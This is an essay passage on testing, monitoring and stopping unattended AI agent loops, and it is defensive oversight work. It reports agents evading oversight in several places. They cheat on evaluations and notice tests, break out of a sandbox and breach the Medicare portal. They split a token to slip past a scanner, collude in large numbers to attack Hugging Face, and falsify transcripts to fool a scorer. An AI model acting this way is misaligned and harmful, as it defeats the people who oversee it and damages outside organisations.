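The estimate varies more than 20-fold depending on the rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate near 270 hours is an extrapolation. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

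Counting cheats as failures is the right rule for someone deciding whether to leave a loop unattended, since an agent that passes a check by exploiting it hasn't done the work. But any cheats METR didn't detect counted as successes, which would make 11.3 hours too high. The figure could also be too low as a measure of ability, because Sol might have honestly solved some of the tasks marked as failures if it hadn't found a shortcut.

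METR also observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR gives no rate for this, but suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but does something harmful in 1% of the runs it believes are real. The bench would show a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in real use, even with a hundred times as many runs.

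A model may also mistake the real world for a test. AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. A model that behaves recklessly only when it thinks nothing is at stake would look worse on an artificial bench than in ordinary work, but would be dangerous in any real task that looks artificial.

METR draws an uncomfortable conclusion. It found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because developers who can catch this much would probably also catch something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it made no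 changes to its conclusions as a result.)

### The best of 100 edits

A bench score can also become inflated when a team uses the same bench to choose among many edits. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50% and a team scores it on 200 tasks. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If an improvement loop then tries 100 edits that have no real effect and scores each one on 200 tasks, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate. The top-scoring edit should therefore score about 59%, although the agent still solves only half of all tasks.

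| Useless edits tried | Expected excess of the best score, 200 tasks | With 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |

These figures assume that the results vary independently from one edit to the next. If the agent always solved 50 of the 200 tasks, never solved another 50, and had an even chance on each of the remaining 100, only the results on those 100 would vary. The best of 100 useless edits would then score about 6 points too high.

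A loop that keeps any edit scoring above its previous best would accept about four of the 100 useless edits and report a gain of nine points. The inflated record would then make real progress harder, because an edit that truly raised the success rate to 53% would have only about a 4% chance of beating 59%.

The loop could instead score the current version again each time it tests an edit. That avoids the inflated record, but the difference between two scores has a standard error of 5 points, so the loop would accept nearly half of the useless edits and about a third of the edits that lowered the true success rate by 2 points.

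Edits that leave the success rate unchanged can still be dangerous. If the bench measures only whether the agent finishes its tasks, the loop is as likely to accept an edit that removes a backup step as one that rewords a comment. If skipping the backup saves enough time to finish a few more tasks, the loop is more likely to accept the edit that removes it.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in a search for better prompts. With eleven open-weight models on maths and law questions, the best prompt scored on average 1 to 3 points above a reference value. Bias doesn't explain the whole gap. The reference is close to a plain average of the shortlisted prompts' scores (a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight), so a prompt that really was better would also exceed it.

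A fairer comparison uses another of their methods, which repeatedly chose the winner on some of the questions and scored it on the others. Winners scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher when the same questions were used for both choosing and scoring. This difference is much smaller than nine points, presumably because the shortlists were short and the prompts gave similar results, but it is enough to reverse a close decision.

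*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent workflow with added planning and verification beat a simpler one by 3.75 percentage points on 40 tasks, each run twice. That is three extra successes in 80 runs. On 40 fresh tasks, the advantage was zero. Forty tasks are too few to show that the two workflows are equally good, but a team that had stopped after the first 40 would have adopted the more complicated one for no demonstrated benefit.

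### Protecting the test tasks

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen version once on tasks that nobody used to choose it. In the example, the winner's expected score on fresh tasks would return to 50%. But if the team rejects the winner because of that score and goes back to the loop, the score has influenced the next choice, so the team needs new tasks for the next decision.

Fresh tasks take a lot of work to create, so the next best approach is to reveal less about the hidden ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger of reusing hidden data with an experiment on random data. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no program could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. An analyst who used the hidden data both to pick 500 attributes and to check the result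 got a score of over 63%.

Their solution is the reusable holdout. The loop can work freely on an open set of tasks. Each time the loop checks an edit, a separate program compares the edit's scores on the open set and on a hidden one. If the scores are close, the program returns the open score, which the loop already has. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. This lets the loop make a very large number of checks, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

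Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder*. The program reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so contestants learn nothing from small lucky gains. After k submissions on n examples, the error in the reported score is at most on the order of (log k/n)^(1/3), while with ordinary reporting it can grow with the square root of k. In the real competition they examined, contestants had overfitted very little even with ordinary reporting, but a loop can submit far more often than most human teams.

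Several copies of a loop can undermine the Ladder if each has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that when competitors have several accounts, the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel agents create the same problem, so a team should keep one record for all copies.

Neither method can make up for having too few tasks. On 200 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, a useless edit has about an 8% chance of scoring five points above that rate, so one of the first dozen or so useless edits would probably pass a five-point margin. The standard correction for multiple tests divides the permitted error rate by the number of edits. For 100 edits and a 5% overall error rate, an edit would have to score about 62% to count as better than 50%. An edit with a true rate of 53% would have less than a 1% chance of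 reaching that score. The team would need about 3,000 tasks to give that edit an even chance of passing the corrected test.

That correction also assumes that someone fixed all 100 edits in advance, but a loop bases each edit on earlier results. The team can limit what the loop learns by returning only "accept" or "reject". If the program accepts at most four of 100 edits, there are about 4.1 million possible sequences of answers, compared with about 10^30 if any sequence can occur. Dwork and colleagues show that the correction then has to cover only the possible sequences, so the team needs fewer hidden tasks when fewer sequences are possible.

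*Veritas* (2026) combines several of these remedies in a loop that improves programs for checking agents' work. The loop divides the tasks into fitting, validation and final test sets, and rejects any edit that mentions a particular task or benchmark. It adopts an edit for a single benchmark only if the gain is larger than the usual noise and a second run confirms it. These precautions seem necessary, because one of the validation sets has only 19 tasks. If a checking program agreed with the official labels on 85% of them, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points.

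The hidden tasks also have to be hard enough to show a difference between two versions of an agent. The gate in *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent, rejected an edit that raised the score on open tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but left the score on hidden tasks at 1.000. The rejection was sensible because the edit doubled the agent's spending. But the hidden tasks couldn't have shown an improvement, because the score on them was already perfect before the edit.

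### When the loop writes its own tests

All of these remedies depend on a test that the agent can't change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens without one by having models edit both a program that plays Atari games and the tests for that program over ten rounds. GPT-5.5's final Pong program got a perfect score on the tests GPT-5.5 had written but lost every game 21–0.

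The researchers then added a hidden audit that compared each new version with the current one and told the agent only whether the new version had passed. In the game Breakout, all six models ended with better programs. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 7.4 to 15.2, compared with a human reference score of 30.5. When the researchers showed the agent the audit's scores, GPT-5.5 reached only 8.3, but two other models did about as well as with the scores hidden. Each result comes from three runs that often varied widely, so the evidence supports using an outside audit much more strongly than it supports hiding the scores.

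Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. The share of good edits the gate rejects plus the share of bad edits it accepts must be at least 1 − d, where d measures how different the evidence looks for good and bad edits. If d is 0.2, a gate that rejects 10% of good edits must accept at least 70% of bad ones. Better judgment can't overcome this limit, so the team needs evidence from outside the loop.

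### Problems that take many rounds to appear

Most bench tasks start from a clean state and end before the agent has accumulated much history. An unattended loop carries its notes, accepted changes and sometimes its own edited instructions into the next night. Some failures can happen only because of what the loop carries over.

The agent's goal can drift as it condenses a long conversation or rewrites its notes. "Repair unreliable tests without weakening them" might become "get the tests to pass". If each summary had a 99% chance of preserving the restriction on weakening tests, the restriction would have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 summaries. A bench of ten-minute tasks may never require a summary, so it may not reveal this problem.

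Memory also allows an attack to take effect long after the agent reads the malicious text. Zhu and colleagues list an agent's knowledge and memory among the resources that an attacker can manipulate. Suppose the loop reads a poisoned page on Monday and saves one of its claims as a useful tip. On Friday it follows the tip, when the page is no longer in its input and the tip looks like its own work. A bench that clears the memory between tasks would record Monday's run as harmless and would not test what happens when the loop uses the tip later.

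Accepted errors can also change what the loop treats as correct. For example, the loop might stop a test from failing at random by letting prices differ by up to one euro. If it adds code two weeks later that rounds prices to the nearest euro, the weakened test will pass. Other programs might then begin to depend on the rounded prices, and by the time someone notices, changing the code to pass the original test would break them. Each of these changes could have passed review on its own.

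*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a score can rise at every step while the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent can solve 20 tasks but needs two hours for each, and the bench stops it after one hour, so it scores 0. Each edit makes the agent fast enough on one task but leaves it unable to solve another. After ten edits, the bench score has risen to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve with enough time has fallen from 20 to 10. A longer time limit would reveal the loss. This can happen without an attacker or cheating, though the proof doesn't establish how often it does.

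Even a well-protected audit can let small losses build up. The audit that Guo and colleagues tested accepts a new version unless it is clearly worse than the current one, which is reasonable when scores are noisy. But if the tolerance were two points, ten accepted edits could lower the audit score by 20 points. Comparing each new version with the original as well can prevent this.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends evaluating these agents over time instead of by a single score. For the nightly loop, a team could run 30 nights in a row on a copy of the repository, keeping the notes and accepted changes from each night. It could plant a false note on the third night and check whether the agent acts on it later. At the end, the original agent and the latest one would attempt the same new tasks. This takes longer than 30 separate tests and counts as only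 one trial of a 30-night run, but separate tests wouldn't reveal these problems.

### How far a bench result goes

The table assumes a well-run bench with enough independent trials and careful scoring.

| | Can establish | Can suggest | Cannot address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | An upper limit on the failure rate for tasks drawn in the same way | The rate for a different mix of the same types | Types of task that the bench left out |
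| Tools and permissions | How often one version failed with one set of permissions | Whether a stricter setting would help | What the agent would do with access it didn't have in the test |
| Attackers | Whether particular attacks still work | Whether a fix also stops similar attacks | What someone who studies the current version will find |
| Test awareness and cheating | That the model is capable of a kind of misbehaviour, if it occurs | How often it would occur in similar real work | How a model behaves when it is sure that nobody is testing it |
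| Selection | The chosen version's success rate, from tasks nobody used to choose it | Which versions deserve a test on fresh tasks | The real gain, from only the scores that selected the winner |
| Long runs | The failure rate for runs of the tested length that start from the same state | Whether a planted error carries over to later runs | Drift that takes more rounds than anyone tested |

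## Monitoring and stopping a loop that nobody is watching

No set of tests covers everything a loop will encounter, so some failures will first appear during real work. A person watching might notice one and stop the agent. In an unattended loop, software has to record what happens, detect failures and stop the agent, and the damage depends largely on how long that takes.

### Damage and delay

A simple estimate of the damage from one failure is:

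damage = immediate harm + (harm per hour × hours until the stop)

If the nightly loop leaves a rented cluster running at $40 an hour, the mistake costs $40 if the team notices after an hour and $2,400 if it notices after a 60-hour weekend, so the loss depends entirely on the delay. If the agent instead deletes a database that has no backup, the team can't recover the data even if it notices a second later.

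Publication is also permanent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found a faster way to train a small language model and was told to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

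Fast detection helps most when there is a gap between the mistake and the harm. A leaked password does no damage until somebody uses it, so a team that notices within minutes can replace it before then. Reviewing records the next day is enough for harm that builds up slowly and can be reversed. The team has to prevent instant, permanent harm by blocking the action or keeping the target out of the agent's reach.

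Suppose the nightly loop starts causing harm at a random moment in the night and continues until it stops running. If the team reads the records at 9 a.m., the harm will last four hours on average, until the loop ends at 6 a.m. A monitor that checks the records every ten minutes and can pause the loop itself would cut that to about five minutes. If the monitor has to wake someone who needs half an hour to respond and another half hour to decide, the average would be 65 minutes, during which the loop would send about 135 more actions to the gate.

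The monitor should pause the loop before asking a person whether it should continue. If it wrongly paused the loop at a random moment on one night in 20, the loop would lose half of that night's work on average, or 2.5% of its working time across all nights.

### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server, and used this to read program files and settings and create a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

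| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team documents the breach | By 12 August | Up to 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | About 1.5 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | About 4 |

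A better monitor could have shortened only the first delay, because OpenAI already knew during the next 29 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. The agent had probably finished with the portal long before then, so a faster warning wouldn't have kept it from reading the files. But Services Australia couldn't fix a vulnerability it didn't know about, and an attacker could also have found it during those 84 days.

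There were signs of trouble at the time. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), the Australian prime minister says the agent found a way around blocks that told it "no". A monitor that counted only refusals by the agent's own action gate would have missed these blocks, because they came from the website. The government's systems didn't detect the breach.

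OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that the wider review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations. OpenAI could do this review because it had kept records, but nobody had examined the relevant ones for nearly two months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologized at an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information.

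### When every step looks acceptable

An action gate checks one request at a time, so it can miss harm that only becomes apparent across a series of requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had to solve. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and had a program join them at runtime, which left the scanner with no complete token to match.

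The sequence is much easier to judge than any of its parts, because the disguised fragments come right after a block. The model also wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner.

Other sequences become harmful as the actions add up. Deleting one obsolete test is routine maintenance, but an agent that deletes 40 in a night has probably removed checks that somebody needed. Ordinary software can catch this by counting deletions, refused requests and connections to new addresses. A language model can then examine the whole run for patterns that the counters don't cover.

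This kind of monitor can use more information than a gate because it doesn't hold up every command. It can spend minutes on a long record, including tool results and the agent's explanations. Those texts can mislead a monitor as well as a gate, so the team should let the monitor pause the loop but never approve an action or loosen a rule.

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms, because seriously harmful nights should be rare. Suppose one night in 200 contains a harmful sequence of actions, and the monitor catches 90% of those nights but also raises an alarm on 2% of the harmless ones. In a year of nightly runs, the team would get about nine alarms, seven of them false. Whoever is on call may learn to dismiss them, just as developers learn to approve permission prompts.

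### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI discovered problems like these during limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Its tests before deployment had missed them. It paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, having found that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer.
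- It added a monitor that examines the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.
- It gave users a better view of long sessions, including the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

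This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish the catch rate, the false-alarm rate or the number of cases it replayed. The replays came from the same kind of incident that the safeguards were designed to prevent, so new kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier action in a replay. OpenAI has since adjusted the system to interrupt people less often. It says this didn't weaken the safeguards, but gives no measurements for the adjusted version.

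The low-severity judgment is also debatable. In one of the misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but it might well run next time. If it had run, it would also have killed any monitor running as an ordinary process under the same user account.

OpenAI's account supports starting with limited access more strongly than it supports the new monitor. The company found failures that its tests had missed and could pause the model because few people depended on it.

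### What many agents add

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a research environment, but OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They worked at OpenAI for six days without payment, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server meant to supply software packages. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

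Running more agents together increases the rate of harm, because all of them can use what one discovers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. A loop that runs 20 copies of an agent should therefore have a shorter permitted delay than one that runs a single copy.

A monitor that examines each agent separately can also miss why an agent is acting. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, which might look like an ordinary mistake in one agent's record. Wijk and colleagues traced assignments in 30 randomly chosen records and found that nine of the agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. To detect such coordination, a monitor has to compare records and watch whatever the agents share, such as a package server or a code host.

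A large group is easier to detect in one respect. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of flagging each agent would have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50. But stopping only the flagged agent would have left the others running and everything it had already shared in place.

### Alerts that didn't stop the run

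OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The agents kept their access to the package server |
| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
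| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package server | Took that server offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests involving the server's access permissions | Stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, so OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the report in similar terms. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

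OpenAI's new procedure aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company knew what to look for when it made the claim, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue, so the rule of pausing a run when in doubt might have made more difference than an earlier alert.

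### Records the agent can't change

The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried hard to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check them for cheating. Some found a way to run a different command from the one that appeared in the transcript. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such substitutions, all small-scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records.

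For the nightly loop, the surrounding program should send each request and its result to a server where the agent has no account. The text of a command can differ from what runs, so the operating system and the network filter outside the container should also record programs started and addresses contacted. A mismatch between those records and the transcript is itself a good reason to pause the loop.

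The agents' reasoning revealed more than their transcripts did. In it, they wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and, according to Wijk and colleagues, seemed uninterested in hiding those thoughts. OpenAI is expanding its monitoring of reasoning to all work in which a model has tools. However, a company that uses someone else's model may not have access to its full reasoning, and an agent might write less openly if it expected someone to read its reasoning.

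### Limits that need no judgment

Some stop rules work even if no monitor detects the problem. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including the runs of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. This and disappointing results led to a large drop in activity against Hugging Face, a week before OpenAI stopped the tests.

OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as they spent longer reasoning. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents are apparently more likely to look for another way to finish a task when they can't do it honestly and have plenty of time left.

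The following limits would suit the nightly loop. The numbers are examples, and software outside the agent's control has to enforce them.

| Limit | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one task | Two hours, or five attempts without progress | Mark the task as unsolved and start the next |
| Time for the whole run | Until 6 a.m. | End the run |
| Spending | Twice the cost of a normal night | End the run |
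| Refusals by the gate or outside systems | Ten in a night | Pause the run and alert someone |
| Contact with the monitor | No signal for ten minutes | Pause the run |

The limit on refusals has to allow for the gate's roughly four false blocks a night. If these were independent, ten or more would occur on about three nights a year. False stops would be more frequent than that, because an agent often retries a blocked action and outside systems also refuse harmless requests. A team should count refusals for a few weeks before it chooses the limit.

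The last limit covers a failure of the monitor itself. If the loop continues only while it receives a regular signal from the monitor, it stops when the monitor crashes, which loses some work but doesn't leave the agent running unobserved.

### Stopping in a safe state

Ending the agent's process may leave a half-finished database update, a server that still costs money or a second agent that the first one started. It can also fail to remove what the agent has already gained. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

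To stop the nightly loop safely, the software would first cancel the agent's credentials and close its network access, which would also limit any helper agents it has started. The software would then either let a short operation finish or undo it, end the remaining processes, and save the records and unfinished work before deleting the container. It would keep all of that night's changes out of the merge queue. A person should decide when to restart the loop, since an automatic restart could repeat the problem.

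Finding everything that has to stop can take days. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools to stop tests by type of agent, task or workload. A smaller team could keep a list of its loops and their credentials, then practise stopping a harmless run and time how long it takes.

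### Auditing a sample

Even a good monitor won't notice every bad change, so people should still read some of the finished work. If they review each output independently with probability a, the chance that they review at least one of k bad outputs is 1 − (1 − a)^k.

| Share reviewed | 1 bad output | 3 bad outputs | 10 bad outputs | 30 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
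| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Reviewing 10% of the nightly loop's 600 changes a month would take 15 hours instead of 150. If ten of the 600 were bad, the audit would have a 65% chance of including at least one.

The figures in the table hold only if reviewers recognize every bad change they read. If they miss 30%, the effective share reviewed falls from 10% to 7%, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten bad changes falls to 52%.

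If a team audits a random 10% of a loop's outputs, the first bad output it reviews will be, on average, the tenth the loop has produced. Reaching the tenth could take a week or a year, depending on how often the loop produces bad outputs. Ten bad outputs may be acceptable if they are clumsy code, but not if they expose customers' data. A team can therefore review every change to sensitive files and a random sample of the rest. It should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the selection can't affect the agent's work.

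Audits are poor at finding rare faults. If one change in 1,000 is bad, a 10% audit of this loop would include a bad one about once every 17 months. A clean audit one month doesn't show that the fault rate is low, because even if 28 of the month's 600 changes were bad, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. Finding one bad change in the sample suggests there were about ten in the whole month, so the team should look for the others as well as fix the one it found.

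### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

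None of this generally requires a person to approve each action. The article comes close to requiring that for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. It would be odd to spell this out for one use if the article already required approval everywhere.

The high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. It would probably cover a loop that ranked job applicants, but usually not one that maintains an ordinary company's code. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028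 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum time for a person to step in, but a stop button is little use when nobody is awake to press it. An operator who wanted to run a high-risk loop overnight would have a stronger case with a monitor that can pause the loop and a person on call with the authority to keep it stopped.

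## Moving a loop from reviewed to unattended operation

A monitor and a person on call limit the damage when a loop goes wrong overnight, but the operator still has to decide when to stop approving actions and, later, when to stop reading every change. A simple rule can guide both decisions, and a team can apply it in stages so that a wrong decision does little harm.

### A rule in two parts

The worst outcome within the agent's permitted scope has to be tolerable or recoverable, however unlikely it is. To check this, the team lists everything the agent could reach and works out what they would do if the agent destroyed or leaked all of it. A backup makes the loss recoverable only if someone has restored data from it and checked the result.

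If the loop meets that condition, the team compares the expected loss per night with and without a reviewer. Unattended operation is justified if

N·b·m_g·D_u + K_u ≤ N·b·m_h·D_r + K_r

The left side is the loss with the gate and monitoring, and the right side is the loss with realistic human review.

| Term | Meaning | How well a team usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Actions sent for approval each night | Exactly |
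| b | Share of those actions that are dangerous | Hardly at all |
| m_g | Gate's miss rate | Roughly, for someone else's tasks |
| m_h | Reviewer's miss rate | Not at all, unless someone has planted dangerous actions |
| D_u, D_r | Average damage from a missed action, unattended and with a reviewer present | By guesswork, until something goes wrong |
| K_u | Cost of the gate, the monitor and false blocks | Well, after a few weeks |
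| K_r | Cost of the reviewer's time and of waiting for them | Well |

Suppose the nightly loop runs in its container, where a missed dangerous action wastes an hour of work, and K_u is half an hour. With one dangerous action a night, a gate that misses 17% of such actions gives an expected loss of about 0.7 hours. A reviewer who misses 86%, as Anthropic's hired testers did, gives about 3.7 hours, of which 2.8 are reading time. The two miss rates come from different sets of actions, but a fairly large error in either would not close the gap.

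If the loop has production access and each miss causes 500 hours of damage, the same comparison gives an average loss of 86 hours a night with the gate and 435 with the reviewer. The gate is again the better option, but no sensible team would accept losing 86 hours a night. The comparison shows only which arrangement is less bad, so a loop that fails the worst-case condition shouldn't run under either.

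The argument depends heavily on how many dangerous actions a realistic reviewer would miss. If a careful reviewer missed just 5%, the gate would lose fewer hours overall only while each missed action caused a loss of less than about 19 hours. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous instead of one in 1,000, that limit would rise to about 190 hours, because the reviewer would spend the same time reading to prevent a tenth as much damage.

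A missed action may also do more damage when nobody is there to notice it. With a miss rate of 17% for the gate and 86% for attended operation, the gate still prevents more damage overall unless an unattended miss does about five times as much damage as an attended one. On ambiguous clean-up jobs, Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 81% for the gate, so an unattended miss would only need to be slightly more damaging than an attended one to cancel the gate's advantage.

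### Four stages

The thresholds below are reasonable starting points for the nightly loop, not established standards. A serious error means a change that would have destroyed data, exposed a secret, opened a security hole or taken the product down if the team had released it. The team should write this definition down before starting, because people tend to find reasons afterwards why a particular failure doesn't count.

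| Stage | Evidence to collect | Threshold to pass | What sends the loop back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: a person decides, and the gate only records its verdict | Both decisions on real actions and on 100 planted dangerous ones | Gate misses at most 13 planted actions and blocks at most 1% of harmless ones | Gate misses an action the team has classed as irreversible (fix the gate and start again) |
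| Low-damage actions: the gate decides for chosen classes of action | Effects of those actions, from records outside the container | 20 nights and 3,000 actions in each class with no effect outside the permitted scope | Any such effect (the class returns to shadow) |
| Reviewed changes: the gate decides on every action in scope, and a person reviews every change | Reviewers' verdicts and the monitor's alarms | 3,000 changes without a serious error | A serious error or an escape from the boundary |
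| Sampled changes: a change gate merges, and people audit 10% | Audits, reverts and incidents | None, because the audits never end | A serious error, or an untested change to the loop |

The shadow stage has to run during the day, when someone is awake to answer. At 1,000 actions a day, a reviewer would spend about 28 hours reading ten days of actions. The reviewer should decide before seeing the gate's verdict, or their answers will be weak evidence of what they would have caught alone. The team can also measure its own m_h by planting dangerous commands that don't run even if approved, as Anthropic did, though reviewers may be more alert than usual if one prompt in 100 is dangerous.

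Thirteen misses in 100 support a miss rate below 20%. That loose standard suits this loop only because the container keeps the damage small. How often the gate and the person agree is a poor substitute for the miss rate, because people approve nearly everything.

Nuro had something like the low-damage stage before auto mode existed. Vorwerck describes a prototype by Nuro engineer Kai Zhou that sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine ones (about 90%) and routed anything sensitive to a person on Slack.

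Jarmak also recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, using only evidence from that class, and always requiring approval for some actions. A thousand harmless library installations are no evidence that the agent deletes branches safely. For the nightly loop, the actions that always need approval would include operations on production data, messages to strangers and edits to the gates themselves.

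A loop can also move backwards, as OpenAI's long-running model did when the company paused access to it. Before the loop returns to the stage it left, the team should at least replay the loop's past failures, as OpenAI did, and add some new tests.

### 150 nights of reviewed changes

At 20 changes a night, the loop produces 3,000 in 150 nights. If reviewers find no serious errors in them, the zero-failure formula supports the claim that the serious-error rate is below about 0.1%. Reviewing them takes 750 hours, which the team would spend anyway while it still reads every change.

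A rate of 0.1% still allows about seven serious errors a year. The 0.1% figure also assumes that the changes are independent. If all 20 changes in a night tended to succeed or fail together, the team would have only 150 trials, enough to support a limit of 2% on the share of nights with a serious error.

Suppose a reviewer finds a serious error on night 100.

| Point in the trial | Serious errors | Upper limit on the rate |
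|---|---|---|
| Night 100, had there been no error | 0 in 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Night 100, with the error | 1 in 2,000 | 0.24% |
| Night 150, with no further error | 1 in 3,000 | 0.16% |
| Night 237, with no further error | 1 in about 4,740 | 0.1% |
| Night 250, after a fix and a fresh start on night 100 | 0 in 3,000 | 0.1%, for the fixed version |

The team can legitimately continue to night 237 only if it decided in advance to allow one error. If it instead fixes the cause of the error, the count starts again.

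Restarting without changing anything is misleading, because a loop with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would eventually produce 3,000 clean changes in a row, after about 950 nights on average. A team that restarts should therefore report every attempt, including failed ones.

Good loops can also fail the test. A loop with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 changes without an error. An operator with a release deadline will be tempted to reclassify errors so that they don't count.

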